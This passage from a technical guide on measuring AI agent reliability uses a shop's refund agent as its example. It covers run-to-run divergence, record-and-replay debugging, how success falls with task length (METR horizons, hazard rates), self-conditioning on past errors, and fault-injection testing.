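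How much inputs matter also depends on the tool. In the Django example, both runs called the same command-line tool, so comparing tool names would have found no difference at that step. When a tool can run any command, the input contains nearly the whole decision. Comparing tool names would also miss the difference between a $40 refund and a $6,000 refund, because both are calls to the same refund tool.

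How consistent the order of actions is across runs also depends on the task. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents are more consistent in the kinds of action they take than in the order, while Yagubyan found the order fairly stable. Many of Yagubyan's tasks allow only one sensible order. For example, the agent can't email Alice before it has her address. The tasks are also short, averaging about two tool calls for easy ones and three for hard ones.

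In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) recorded agents doing two kinds of simulated financial work. In one, the agent handled alerts about suspicious payments and had three lookup tools. In the other, it handled errors in financial data and had six tools, including ones for making repairs and for passing a case to a person. The table gives the share of cases on which every run agreed.

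| Model and task | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, payment alerts | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, payment alerts | 86% | 100% | 92% |

None of the three lookups for payment alerts obviously needs the result of another, so Sonnet could use them all in any order. For data errors, it had more tools to choose from, and both the tools it used and their order varied. These figures can't be compared directly with Yagubyan's, because one swapped pair of lookups makes a case count as different here but only lowers his average. Sonnet also ran each case three times, while GPT-OSS ran each eight times, and more runs give more chances for a difference to appear.

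GPT-OSS was more consistent in the order it used tools than in its decisions. In three cases it used the same tools in the same order on every run but reached different decisions. When Sonnet handled a negative trade price, all three runs ended with the decision "quarantine", but only one also requested human review. The matching decisions are uncertain evidence that the runs agreed, because the testing program filled in "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a decision in the model's output.

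Runs of the same task often take different actions early on, but when they first differ depends on the task and the model. Yagubyan found that 60% of first differences came in the first two steps, and he suggests monitoring just those steps. This result is to be expected for tasks with two or three calls, and it may not hold for longer ones. In Mehta's question-answering tests, the first difference came at step 2 on 50.5% of questions for Llama 3.1 70B, but on only 4–6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

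Clearer instructions may help more than a different model. In Yagubyan's study, vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" had an average input score of 0.52, compared with 0.72 for well-specified tasks. The study included only four such requests, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Whether "chaos" is the right word

Bjarnason and colleagues call the spread of an early difference a butterfly effect. Li, Leng and colleagues go further and conclude that language models are chaotic systems in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025).

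In mathematics, a chaotic system follows a fixed rule with no randomness and stays within limits, yet two almost identical starting points separate exponentially. The gap after t steps is roughly the starting gap multiplied by e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. A positive exponent is the usual sign of chaos. In the logistic map x → 4x(1 − x), the gap doubles at each step on average, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69.

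A forecaster can use the exponent λ to estimate how long a forecast will last, because a starting gap of δ grows to about 1 after ln(1/δ)/λ steps. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains this calculation and lists an exponent of this kind, not yet measured for language models, among its open problems. Li and colleagues calculated a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent", but they followed differences through the layers of the network rather than from one generated token to the next, so the shop can't use it to predict how quickly two runs will separate.

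In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) followed the text generated by a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. They set the temperature to zero and made tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. They then compared the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it calculates for each token before making a prediction.

In about 90% of pairs, the runs at first produced identical tokens, and their hidden states could move closer together. Then one token differed and the hidden states abruptly separated. Exponential curves generally fitted this pattern badly. Jaca and colleagues say that because tokens are discrete, they can't obtain a robust overall estimate of the Lyapunov exponent. They suggest counting the tokens before the first difference instead.

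They also limited how far back the model could look. With a moderate window, the runs never diverged once identical new tokens had filled it, because the model could no longer look back at the altered prompt. With a large enough window, the runs still diverged, but later.

This matters for agents because the surrounding program carries text from one call to the next. If two runs have the same text and the same environment state, no hidden difference builds up between them, apart from tiny rounding differences in any calculations the server has stored. They will diverge when a random draw selects different tokens, a near-tie between tokens resolves differently, or a tool returns a different result.

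Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found something closer to true chaos in a modified system. At each step, he fed back a weighted average of all the possible tokens instead of one chosen token, so differences could be as small as he liked. This let him calculate Lyapunov exponents. Depending on the settings, the loop either repeated itself or was chaotic. In the smallest model he tested, changing how the computer grouped requests into batches altered the text of 173 out of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 out of 192 repeating ones. However, Jones points out that ordinary generation, with sampled tokens and a growing text, is a different system.

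"Chaos" is a reasonable loose description of an agent at temperature zero, where rounding errors can change a whole run. It is misleading for an agent at its usual temperature, because most of the divergence there comes from random draws. The word also implies that forecasts get worse at a measurable rate, and there isn't yet such a rate for agents. "Branching" would be more accurate, since runs match until a particular token or tool result differs.

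Runs that diverge can still reach the same outcome. In Yagubyan's tests, fewer than 5% of final messages matched word for word, but 77.1% of runs were correct. In the coding results, Devstral-2 on nano-agent solved 63.5% of tasks on average. In sets of five runs, all five solved the task 49.1% of the time and at least one did 76.2% of the time, so all five failed 23.8% of the time. The five runs therefore agreed on success or failure for about 73% of tasks, compared with only about 11% if every task had the same 63.5% chance of being solved. Whether this agent succeeds depends largely on the task, even though its runs diverge almost immediately.

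### Separating the model's variation from the tools'

Programmers often debug ordinary software by recording a run and replaying it. As *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) explains, most of a program is deterministic, so they need to log only the nondeterministic events, such as outside inputs, and feed them back at the right points. In an agent, those events are mainly the model's outputs and the tool results. Developers can replay some of them and let the others vary to find out where the variation between runs comes from.

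1. **Record a run.** For each model call, the program saves the full prompt, the settings and the output. For each tool call, it saves the exact inputs, the result and any error. It should also save clock times and a copy of the order database from the start of the run. The cost is small. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, measured an extra 23 millionths of a second per recorded call. The records may contain customers' personal details, which the shop should remove.

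2. **Replay everything.** The program uses the recorded model outputs and tool results, with nothing live. The connecting code should build exactly the same prompts as before. If it doesn't, something that nobody recorded is affecting the run, such as today's date in the instructions.

3. **Replay the tools with the model live.** The tool results stay fixed while the model generates new output, many times over. Any variation now comes from the model and the servers it runs on.

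4. **Fix the model's output and vary the tools.** The program sends the recorded requests to live tools, in a test copy of the shop's systems, at different times of day and with other programs running. Any variation in the results now comes from the tools and the rest of the environment.

5. **Run both live and compare.** This is the repeated-run test from the previous section.

Suppose the recorded run correctly paid $40, and the shop does 1,000 runs of each test. 120 runs end differently when only the model is live, 30 when only the tools are live, because the payment fails, and 190 when both are live. If the model and the tools caused problems independently, the last figure would be about 146. The other 44 probably come from interactions between the two, as when a payment times out and the model then generates a second refund request. With only 100 runs of each test, the excess would be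 about 4, which could easily be due to chance.

To study these combined failures, the shop can insert a timeout into the recorded results and let the model continue live from there. Step 4 can't reveal them, because a fixed list of requests doesn't react to a timeout.

Step 4 is also a good way to test a repair. Chawla and Koul built six recorded incidents, including a refund whose amount came from the order number and an invoice in the wrong currency. They replayed the model's recorded request to a new version of the tool. In all six, the test failed the faulty tool and passed the repaired one. These were three-step incidents with a simulated model, so they show that the method works but not how many real faults it would catch. The shop could test a new refund tool the same way, by sending it the recorded $6,000 request from the yen order and checking that it refuses.

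### When the agent makes a call that nobody recorded

Step 3 works only while the live model keeps making the recorded requests. If the record contains a policy search for "faulty goods" and the model now searches for "damaged goods", the record has no answer to return. Khatchadourian warns that, for this reason, a fixed list of responses isn't enough, and that testers need an explicit rule for calls that don't match the record.

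The worst response is to return the recorded answer anyway. The agent would receive the 30-day rule in reply to a different question, and the replay would hide the difference the shop wanted to find. This can happen if the replay program matches calls only by their name and position. Chawla and Koul's program returns the third recorded result for the third call to a tool, and raises an error if the number of calls changes. They acknowledge that it misses a change in the order of calls if the number of calls stays the same. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) is stricter and requires the program to check both the position and the content of each request before returning a recorded result.

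A strict check also rejects harmless changes, such as a capital letter in a name. The shop can set the program to ignore these, but the program should still reject a changed amount or order number.

When a request is new, the shop can stop the run and record the step as the first difference in actions. This shows clearly where runs diverge, but not how they end. To find out how they end, the shop needs working tools connected to the saved copy of the database, so that a search for "damaged goods" gets the answer it would have got on the day. The shop can do this easily for its own order and policy tools, but not for a live website that has since changed or a customer who never received the question. A simulated customer can reply in her place.

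### Finding the step that decided the outcome

Once the tools can answer new requests, the shop can test which step made the outcomes differ. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps the run unchanged up to a chosen step, has the model generate that step again, and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times for each step and compares the outcomes.

The results are easy to misread. Take run 2 of the kettle case, which asked for a photograph:

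| Step generated again | Share of new runs with an immediate refund |
|---|---|
| Order lookup | 54% |
| Policy search | 54% |
| Decision after reading the rule | 2% |

The order lookup appears to matter as much as the policy search, but only because restarting from the lookup also gives the agent a new policy search. Shah's solution is to choose the latest step at which restarting still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. Here that is the policy search, provided the shop can't distinguish the final decision's 2% from zero. With thousands of runs it could, and the latest such step would then be the final decision. The shop should therefore also decide how large an effect must be to count.

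This method can identify the choice that led to a wrong refund, which often can't be done by reading the log. The step that pays the refund is easy to find, but the choice may have come earlier. Shah notes that when researchers asked language models to pick the faulty step from a log, the best were right only about 14% of the time. He has checked his own method only on artificial cases with known causes. It doesn't cover real tools with side effects, so the shop would have to use test copies of its tools.

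## Estimating how reliability falls as tasks get longer

The shop's agent makes about six model calls to process a refund. Suppose the manager now wants it to work through 100 disputed orders in a single run and then write a summary for the accountant. She has thousands of records of single refunds but none of a job this long, so she has to estimate its success rate from the short ones.

### Multiplying the chances

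If a task has n independent steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, then the task succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would complete the task about 90% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps a task can have before the success rate falls to a chosen level s. The result is ln(s)/ln(p).

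| Success per step | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest feasible task ten times longer, even though the gain is tiny on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues had models look up words in a list and add the numbers beside them. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one reply with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. If errors were independent, those results would mean success rates of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step, a difference that a short test could hardly detect.

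The formula also assumes that p is the same for every job. Suppose the refund agent gets every step right on nine jobs out of ten and 90% of steps right on the tenth, for an average of 99%. It would complete about 90% of 100-step jobs, but the manager would calculate 37% from the average.

### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied similar reasoning to data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR gives agents tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. For each agent, METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and uses it to find the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour completes about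 half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the agent may work much faster.

Ord's model says that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. The chance of failing in the next minute, if nothing has gone wrong so far, is the hazard rate. When it is constant, success falls in the same way as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. For a task of length t:

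success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is p^n with n counting minutes instead of steps, which avoids having to decide what counts as a step.

The model predicts that the horizon for a success rate q is ln(q)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. This factor is 0.322 for 80%, about 1/7 for 90%, about 1/70 for 99% and about 1/700 for 99.9%. METR had found that horizons were doubling every seven months, so Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

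Ord had one pair of figures to check this against. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model METR had tested, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes from the 50% horizon, which he considered close enough, given how noisy the measurements were. He also judged by eye that his curve fitted the data for six agents roughly as well as METR's, which has an extra parameter, and he called for a proper statistical test.

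People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they managed over 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the human data mixed people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

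### Where the model fails

METR later measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same original set of tasks. A constant hazard rate implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

Other models show the same pattern as Opus 4.5. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refitted METR's curves using METR's published results for individual runs. On METR's enlarged set of 228 tasks, the 80% horizon was less than a quarter of the 50% horizon for nine of the ten strongest models, whereas the half-life model predicts about a third.

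Ord later withdrew the constant hazard rate and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepted a new analysis in which the rate falls as a task proceeds. If that were right, an agent that had survived the first hour of a job would be less likely to fail in the second, and the manager could worry a little less once the refund agent had handled its first 30 orders.

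There is another explanation, which Ord had raised in a footnote to his first paper. Some tasks may be harder than others of the same length. Suppose that 30% of tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and 70% are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. Each task has a perfectly constant hazard rate, but the average over all the tasks looks quite different from a single half-life:

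| Task length | Success with one half-life of 4 h 49 min | Success with the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 64% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 23% |

This made-up mixture matches both of Opus 4.5's measured horizons. The agent fails many of the hard tasks early, which lowers the success rate on short tasks. Nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easy ones, so the success rate falls more slowly there. The hazard rate appears to decline, although it doesn't decline within any task.

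The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a job that has already started. The difference also matters for planning, because the manager may be able to tell hard jobs from easy ones. In the mixture, the 80% horizon is more than three hours for easy tasks and about six minutes for hard ones, so the overall horizon of 27 minutes is too short for the easy tasks and too long for the hard ones. An analysis that Zhao cites found that allowing for differences in difficulty changed METR's 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

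The last row of the table is at about the limit of what METR can measure reliably. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because few of them take that long. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, and for the strongest agents it has hardly any longer ones.

### What repeated runs add

Zhao proves that METR's curves can't show whether the hazard rate falls within a task. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of constant hazard rates can produce METR's type of curve exactly. A mixture in which every task's hazard rate rises can also produce it. Measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't help, because the different explanations predict the same curve.

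Running each task more than once does help. With a constant hazard rate, succeeding twice at a 27-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at a 54-minute task. In the mixture above, both probabilities are 70%. If the hazard rate rises during a task, failure is more likely in the second half of the 54-minute task than in the first, so two successes at 27 minutes are more likely than one at 54. If the hazard rate falls, they are less likely. A tester can therefore check whether the hazard rate changes during a task by comparing the curve for "both runs succeed" with the ordinary curve at twice the task length.

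Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no model whose results showed a falling hazard rate. For each of the five strongest models on the original tasks, including Opus 4.5, the results suggested a rising one. An analysis of pass^4 that Zhao cites also suggests rising hazard rates. Requiring four successes in four attempts shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4, whereas constant hazard rates would shorten it by a factor of 4.

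There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence. The paper is a preprint by one person, who states that AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting. On the enlarged set of tasks, the main analysis pointed to a rising hazard rate for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually been timed on. The method also assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent, but runs that start together may share a faulty server. Zhao therefore also compared only runs from different batches. This was possible for five of the ten models and gave the same answer for three.

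Even if the pattern is real, agents may not be getting worse as they go along. METR never tests the same task at two lengths, and a four-hour task may be more than twice as difficult for an agent as a two-hour one, for example because it requires a kind of planning that shorter tasks don't. Zhao suggests testing agents on the first quarter, half and whole of the same task, with several runs of each.

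The manager is in a better position than METR because she can choose the length of her job. Runs of 10, 20 and 40 orders drawn from the same pile differ mainly in length.

### Errors that agents repair and errors that spread

The formula p^n assumes that any mistake fails the whole task, so it underestimates the reliability of an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes. If the refund agent errs on 1% of steps but catches four out of five errors before they do any harm, only 0.2% of steps cause a failure, and it completes 82% of 100-step jobs instead of 37%. The agent can catch an error only if something reveals it, such as a customer's name that doesn't match the order, and it can't reverse a refund it has already sent.

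The formula overestimates reliability if p falls during a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this with their word-and-number task, which they designed to require no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and reported the new running total. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation got longer.

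This decline could come from the longer prompt itself or from the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's past answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Very large models, with over 200 billion weights, were nearly perfect. But all of these models, including the largest, did worse as the history contained more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because training teaches models to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of wrong sums tends to continue with more of them.

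Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the right answer rather than produce a likely continuation, or because the software deleted their earlier reasoning, so they approached each turn afresh. For models that didn't reason, deleting old turns from the prompt reduced the effect, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully remove it.

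Most current agents use reasoning models, so self-conditioning in this simple form may now be less common. The task is also artificial, although Sinha and colleagues report finding the effect in agent benchmarks, including GAIA. The refund agent's old mistakes can also reach new prompts through its memory file. If the agent misreads a date and records that a customer is "not entitled to refunds", that note will be in the prompt the next time the customer writes.

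Self-conditioning raises the expected number of mistakes in a run without changing the chance of a run with none. Suppose the agent mishandles 1% of orders until its first mistake and 5% after that. The chance of handling 100 orders without a mistake is still 37%, because the higher rate applies only after a run has gone wrong. But the average number of mishandled orders rises from 1 to about 2.5, and the extra mistakes all fall in runs that already had one. The accountant, who needs every order to be right, would get a clean file just as often, but more customers would have their orders mishandled.

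The shop can test for self-conditioning in the same way. Staff take a recorded run, make some of the earlier decisions wrong, and check whether the agent handles the next order worse than it does with the correct record.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) shows how agents can fail in a job with many steps. The agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best models of early 2025 made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Typically the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and then rarely recovered. These failures weren't clearly related to when the model's context filled up, so a larger memory wouldn't obviously have prevented them. Because results varied so much between runs, the average profit is a poor predictor of how the next run will go.

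### Whether long tasks fail in the same way each time

Failures on long tasks, like those of agents A and B, may be consistent or random. If they are random, a second attempt has a good chance of working.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by dividing an AI system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers to the same question differ. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it is 0 if the system always makes the same mistake and close to 1 if nearly all of its error comes from variance. A refund agent has a bias if it refuses every gift-card refund, while its error is mostly variance if it occasionally refuses to refund a cracked kettle, with no pattern to the refusals.

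The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all available by the summer of 2025. Hägele and colleagues generally took at least 30 samples for each question, and they measured error differently for different tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do | How the paper measures error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities with the right answer using logarithms |
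| SWE-bench Verified | Fix problems in real software | Squared error on each automated test of the code |
| Safety questions, multiple choice | Answer questions about matters such as being switched off | KL divergence |
| Safety questions, free text | Answer similar questions in its own words | No error measure, only how much the answers vary |
| Artificial optimisation task | Imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface | Squared distance from the lowest point, scaled to the shape of the surface |

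Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned and the coding tasks by how many actions it took. In all these settings, error-incoherence was higher in the longer groups.

Questions that get longer reasoning are usually harder, so this comparison can't separate length from difficulty. The paper therefore also compares a model's answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Splitting the coding runs by number of actions gave a similar result.

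The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all the MMLU questions. The share of the remaining error that came from variance fell on the easy questions and stayed the same or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. In the artificial task, bias fell much faster than variance as models got larger, which suggests that they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

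When Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from up to 32 samples of o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples, as statistical theory predicts, but bias did not change. In their summary of the paper, they warn that averaging may be impractical for agents whose actions can't be undone. The shop would have to combine several answers for each step before acting on it.

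If the length result holds for the refund agent, the manager should expect failures on her 100-order job to be harder to predict than failures on single refunds. Knowing that one run went wrong on order 61 would be less useful for predicting where the next run will fail.

### A problem with the measure

Error-incoherence has an awkward property on tasks that an agent either passes or fails. For one such task, we score success as 1 and failure as 0, so the right answer is always 1, and we call the success rate p.

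1. The squared error is 0 for a success and 1 for a failure, so the average error is 1 − p.
2. The average outcome is p, so bias² is (1 − p)².
3. The variance is what remains, (1 − p) − (1 − p)², which equals p(1 − p).
4. Dividing the variance by the error gives p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p.

Error-incoherence therefore equals the success rate. If an agent's success rate rose from 10% to 99%, its error-incoherence would rise from 0.10 to 0.99, even though its outcomes would now almost always be the same.

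For several tasks, the paper divides the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. The result is an average success rate weighted towards the tasks the agent fails more often. Agent A from the earlier comparison, which always fails the same one of five refund cases, scores 0. Agent B, which has an 80% chance of success on every case, scores 0.8. The measure distinguishes consistent failures from random ones, as intended, but it can't be used alone to compare a strong agent with a weak one.

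This arithmetic applies to the SWE-bench results, where Hägele and colleagues use squared error on tests that the code passes or fails. o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence on the shorter tasks and performed poorly overall, as one would expect if the score partly reflects success. The arithmetic doesn't apply to the multiple-choice results. A model that never gets a question right might choose the same wrong option every time or scatter its answers over three of them, and these get different scores on the paper's measures even though p is 0 in both cases. It also doesn't apply to the free-text answers or the artificial task, which aren't pass or fail.

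The success rate alone doesn't explain the main finding, that error-incoherence rose with task length on SWE-bench. Models passed fewer tests on the longer tasks, which by itself should have lowered error-incoherence. Some of the rise could come from the test's rules. Hägele and colleagues stopped any run that reached 250 messages or one hour and scored it as though the agent had changed nothing. On long tasks, some runs may hit that limit while others finish, which would add variation that has little to do with the agent's decisions.

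### The critics and a reply

The paper attracted strong criticism online, much of it about the word "incoherence". The first version of the summary used "incoherence" rather than "error incoherence", and many readers took it to mean that an AI system was confused or had no stable aims. Critics pointed out that a model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent, while an excellent model whose few errors are random counts as very incoherent. Variation can even be a sign of skill, since a good poker player has to vary her play.

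They also thought the paper overstated its result on model size. Its abstract says that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but by one critic's count, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments. The same critic thought the finding on length was sound and could have been the paper's main claim.

Another critic also questioned the finding on length, arguing that some questions may have only one answer that a short argument could plausibly support, but several that a long argument could. Longer samples would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model. Comparing longer and shorter answers to the same question doesn't rule this out. A third objection was that the result is trivial, because harder tasks naturally lead to more random mistakes. This objection fails for pass/fail tasks because, as the arithmetic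 above shows, more failures on a task lower its score.

A co-author of the paper replied that the summary had been written in haste, apologised, and said the team had revised it. The new version states that error-incoherence is only the share of error that comes from variance, separate from the amount of error. It now describes the relationship with model intelligence as "inconsistent". He defended the rest, saying that more intelligent systems did make less consistent errors in two of the three settings the paper highlights, and that the link with length was extremely robust. He also argued that trends measured in existing models are a better guide to future models than thought experiments.

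The experiments are weak evidence on whether a future, far more capable AI system would pursue a goal of its own, which is what much of the argument was about. They are better evidence of what to expect from an agent on a long job, although the models are now more than a year old. The critics' point about plausible answers matters less to someone who only needs a forecast. If longer runs of a certain kind of job vary more, the manager should allow for that, whether the cause is the agent or the job.

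### Fitting a curve for the refund agent

The manager should measure success at several job lengths rather than calculate the success rate of a 100-order job from single refunds, because p^n could be too high or too low and she has no way to tell which. Staff might draw many random sets each of 5, 10, 20 and 40 past orders, then run the agent on each set several times in a copy of the shop's systems, preferably on different days. If success means that every payment is correct, staff should also count the wrong payments in each run, since a run with one error and a run with thirty both fail.

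She then fits a curve. Fitting at least two kinds is useful because curves that nearly match over the lengths she tested can differ widely at longer ones. Suppose the measured success rates are about 95%, 90%, 80% and 66%. Ord's curve fits these rates with a half-life of 67 orders. The type of curve METR uses also fits them, here as 1/(1 + n/80) for n orders.

| Orders in one run | Half-life curve | METR-type curve |
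|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 94% |
| 10 | 90% | 89% |
| 20 | 81% | 80% |
| 40 | 66% | 67% |
| 100 | 36% | 44% |
| 200 | 13% | 29% |

The two curves differ by at most about 1.3 percentage points up to 40 orders, and it would take thousands of runs at each length to tell which is right. At 200 orders, one predicts more than twice as many successes as the other. Neither accounts for events that happen only in long runs, such as the program shortening the conversation when it no longer fits in the prompt. A curve is useful for estimating success at 30 orders, between two lengths that the shop has tested, but forecasts should not go beyond the longest job tested.

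If the manager needs to know how long a job can be at 99% success, she also shouldn't estimate it from the 50% point. For Opus 4.5, that method would have made even the 80% horizon more than three times too long. Short jobs are quick to run, so she can test them directly.

If she still wants to process all 100 orders, she can run a few dozen jobs of that length and count how many succeed. Or she can divide the orders into batches of 20, start each batch with a clean prompt and have someone check the payments before they go out. She has already measured the failure rate at that length, so she can expect about one batch in five to need correcting.

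## Testing for environment states nobody anticipated

So far, the shop has tested the agent on past orders, with tools that mostly behaved normally. In service, the agent will encounter environment states that no test included, as it did when the customer in Japan asked for a refund in yen.

Staff can't cover all the unanticipated states by writing more test cases, because there are too many states. Even 20 yes/no conditions, such as whether the payment system is slow or whether the order is in dollars, can combine in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways. At one minute per run, testing each combination once would take about two years, and each would need more than one run because the agent's output varies.

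The agent's own actions create more states. After it has paid a refund, emailed the customer and added a note to the memory file, its next step starts from a state that all three actions have changed. A timeout during the order lookup is harmless, but a timeout just after the agent pays a refund can lead it to pay a second one. The list of 20 also contains only conditions that somebody thought of.

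### Kinds of surprise

The most obvious surprises are faults, such as a tool crashing, timing out or returning an error. Formats change when a supplier renames a field or swaps the day and the month. Data can be stale, or two tools can return conflicting data. Permissions can also be wrong. An agent with too few gets stuck and somebody notices, but extra permissions cause no trouble until the agent uses them. Other agents and people also work on the same orders, and may change a record between two of the agent's steps.

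Researchers who test agents use similar lists. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses five categories: documentation that no longer matches the tool, requests that get garbled on the way to the tool, tools that fail while running, results in an unexpected format, and sources that conflict. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) also includes authorisation failures.

A surprising run may involve both an unexpected environment state and an unexpected choice by the agent. In the yen case, the shop didn't expect an order in yen, and the agent requested 6,000 dollars instead of passing the case to staff. Staff can find orders in yen by searching the order database, without running the agent. To learn how the agent responds to them, they have to put it in that state many times, because it might ask for help in 90 of 100 runs and overpay in the other 10.

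### Turning assumptions into tests

Staff can look for surprises by writing down what they take for granted and then making it false.

1. **List the assumptions.** For each tool and each instruction, staff ask what must be true of the outside world for it to work. "Refund within 30 days of delivery" assumes, for example, that the order has a single delivery date.
2. **Negate each one.** The opposite should be a specific state that staff can create, such as an order that arrived in two parcels a month apart.
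3. **Check whether the state already exists.** Sometimes a search or a short script is enough. If staff assume that the test system can't reach real bank accounts, they should try to reach one from it.
4. **Decide what counts as acceptable.** If a payment confirmation goes missing, the agent might pass the case to staff or check whether the money went out, but it must not pay twice.
5. **Inject the fault.** A small program between the agent and its tools delays, alters or withholds a result. Engineers have long used fault injection on other systems because, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains, many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. ToolMisuseBench fixes a seed so that it can replay the same faults for every agent.
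6. **Repeat, then combine.** Staff run each test several times, first with one broken assumption and then with two.

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which Rabanser and several colleagues wrote, recommends testing with the three kinds of disturbance from their own robustness tests. It also points to car safety testing, which looks for situations that arise even when every component works as designed, as Perrow's accidents do.

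For the refund agent, a first list might have ten assumptions:

| What the shop assumes | State that breaks the assumption | Kind of surprise | Tests that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order lookup answers promptly | The first lookup times out | Fault | 2, 3, 6 |
| The payment system confirms every payment | It pays but sends no confirmation | Fault | 2, 3, 4 |
| Prices are in dollars | The order is in yen | Changed format | 2, 4, 5 |
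| Dates have the month first | The order tool puts the day first | Changed format | 2, 4, 6 |
| The order record shows earlier refunds | The record updates only at night | Stale data | 2, 3, 5 |
| The policy tool returns one rule | It returns two rules that disagree | Contradictory data | 3, 4, 5 |
| The agent can read only this customer's orders | It can read every customer's orders | Wrong permissions | 3, 5, 6 |
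| The agent's payment login works | The login has expired | Wrong permissions | 4, 5, 6 |
| Nobody else handles the order during the run | A member of staff refunds it halfway through | Other people | 3, 4, 6 |
| The messages come from a person | The customer's own agent writes them and sends each one twice | Other agents | 2, 5, 6 |

Tests that break one assumption at a time would miss the double refund described earlier, which happens only when the confirmation goes missing and the order record is also out of date.

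Ten yes/no conditions have 1,024 combinations. If the shop tests only the normal state, each broken assumption alone and each pair, it needs 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 tests. There is some evidence that testing pairs catches most problems in ordinary software. In 2004, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied failure reports from four kinds of software and found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger 70% to 97% of the failures. None of that software contained a language model, so the figure for agents may differ.

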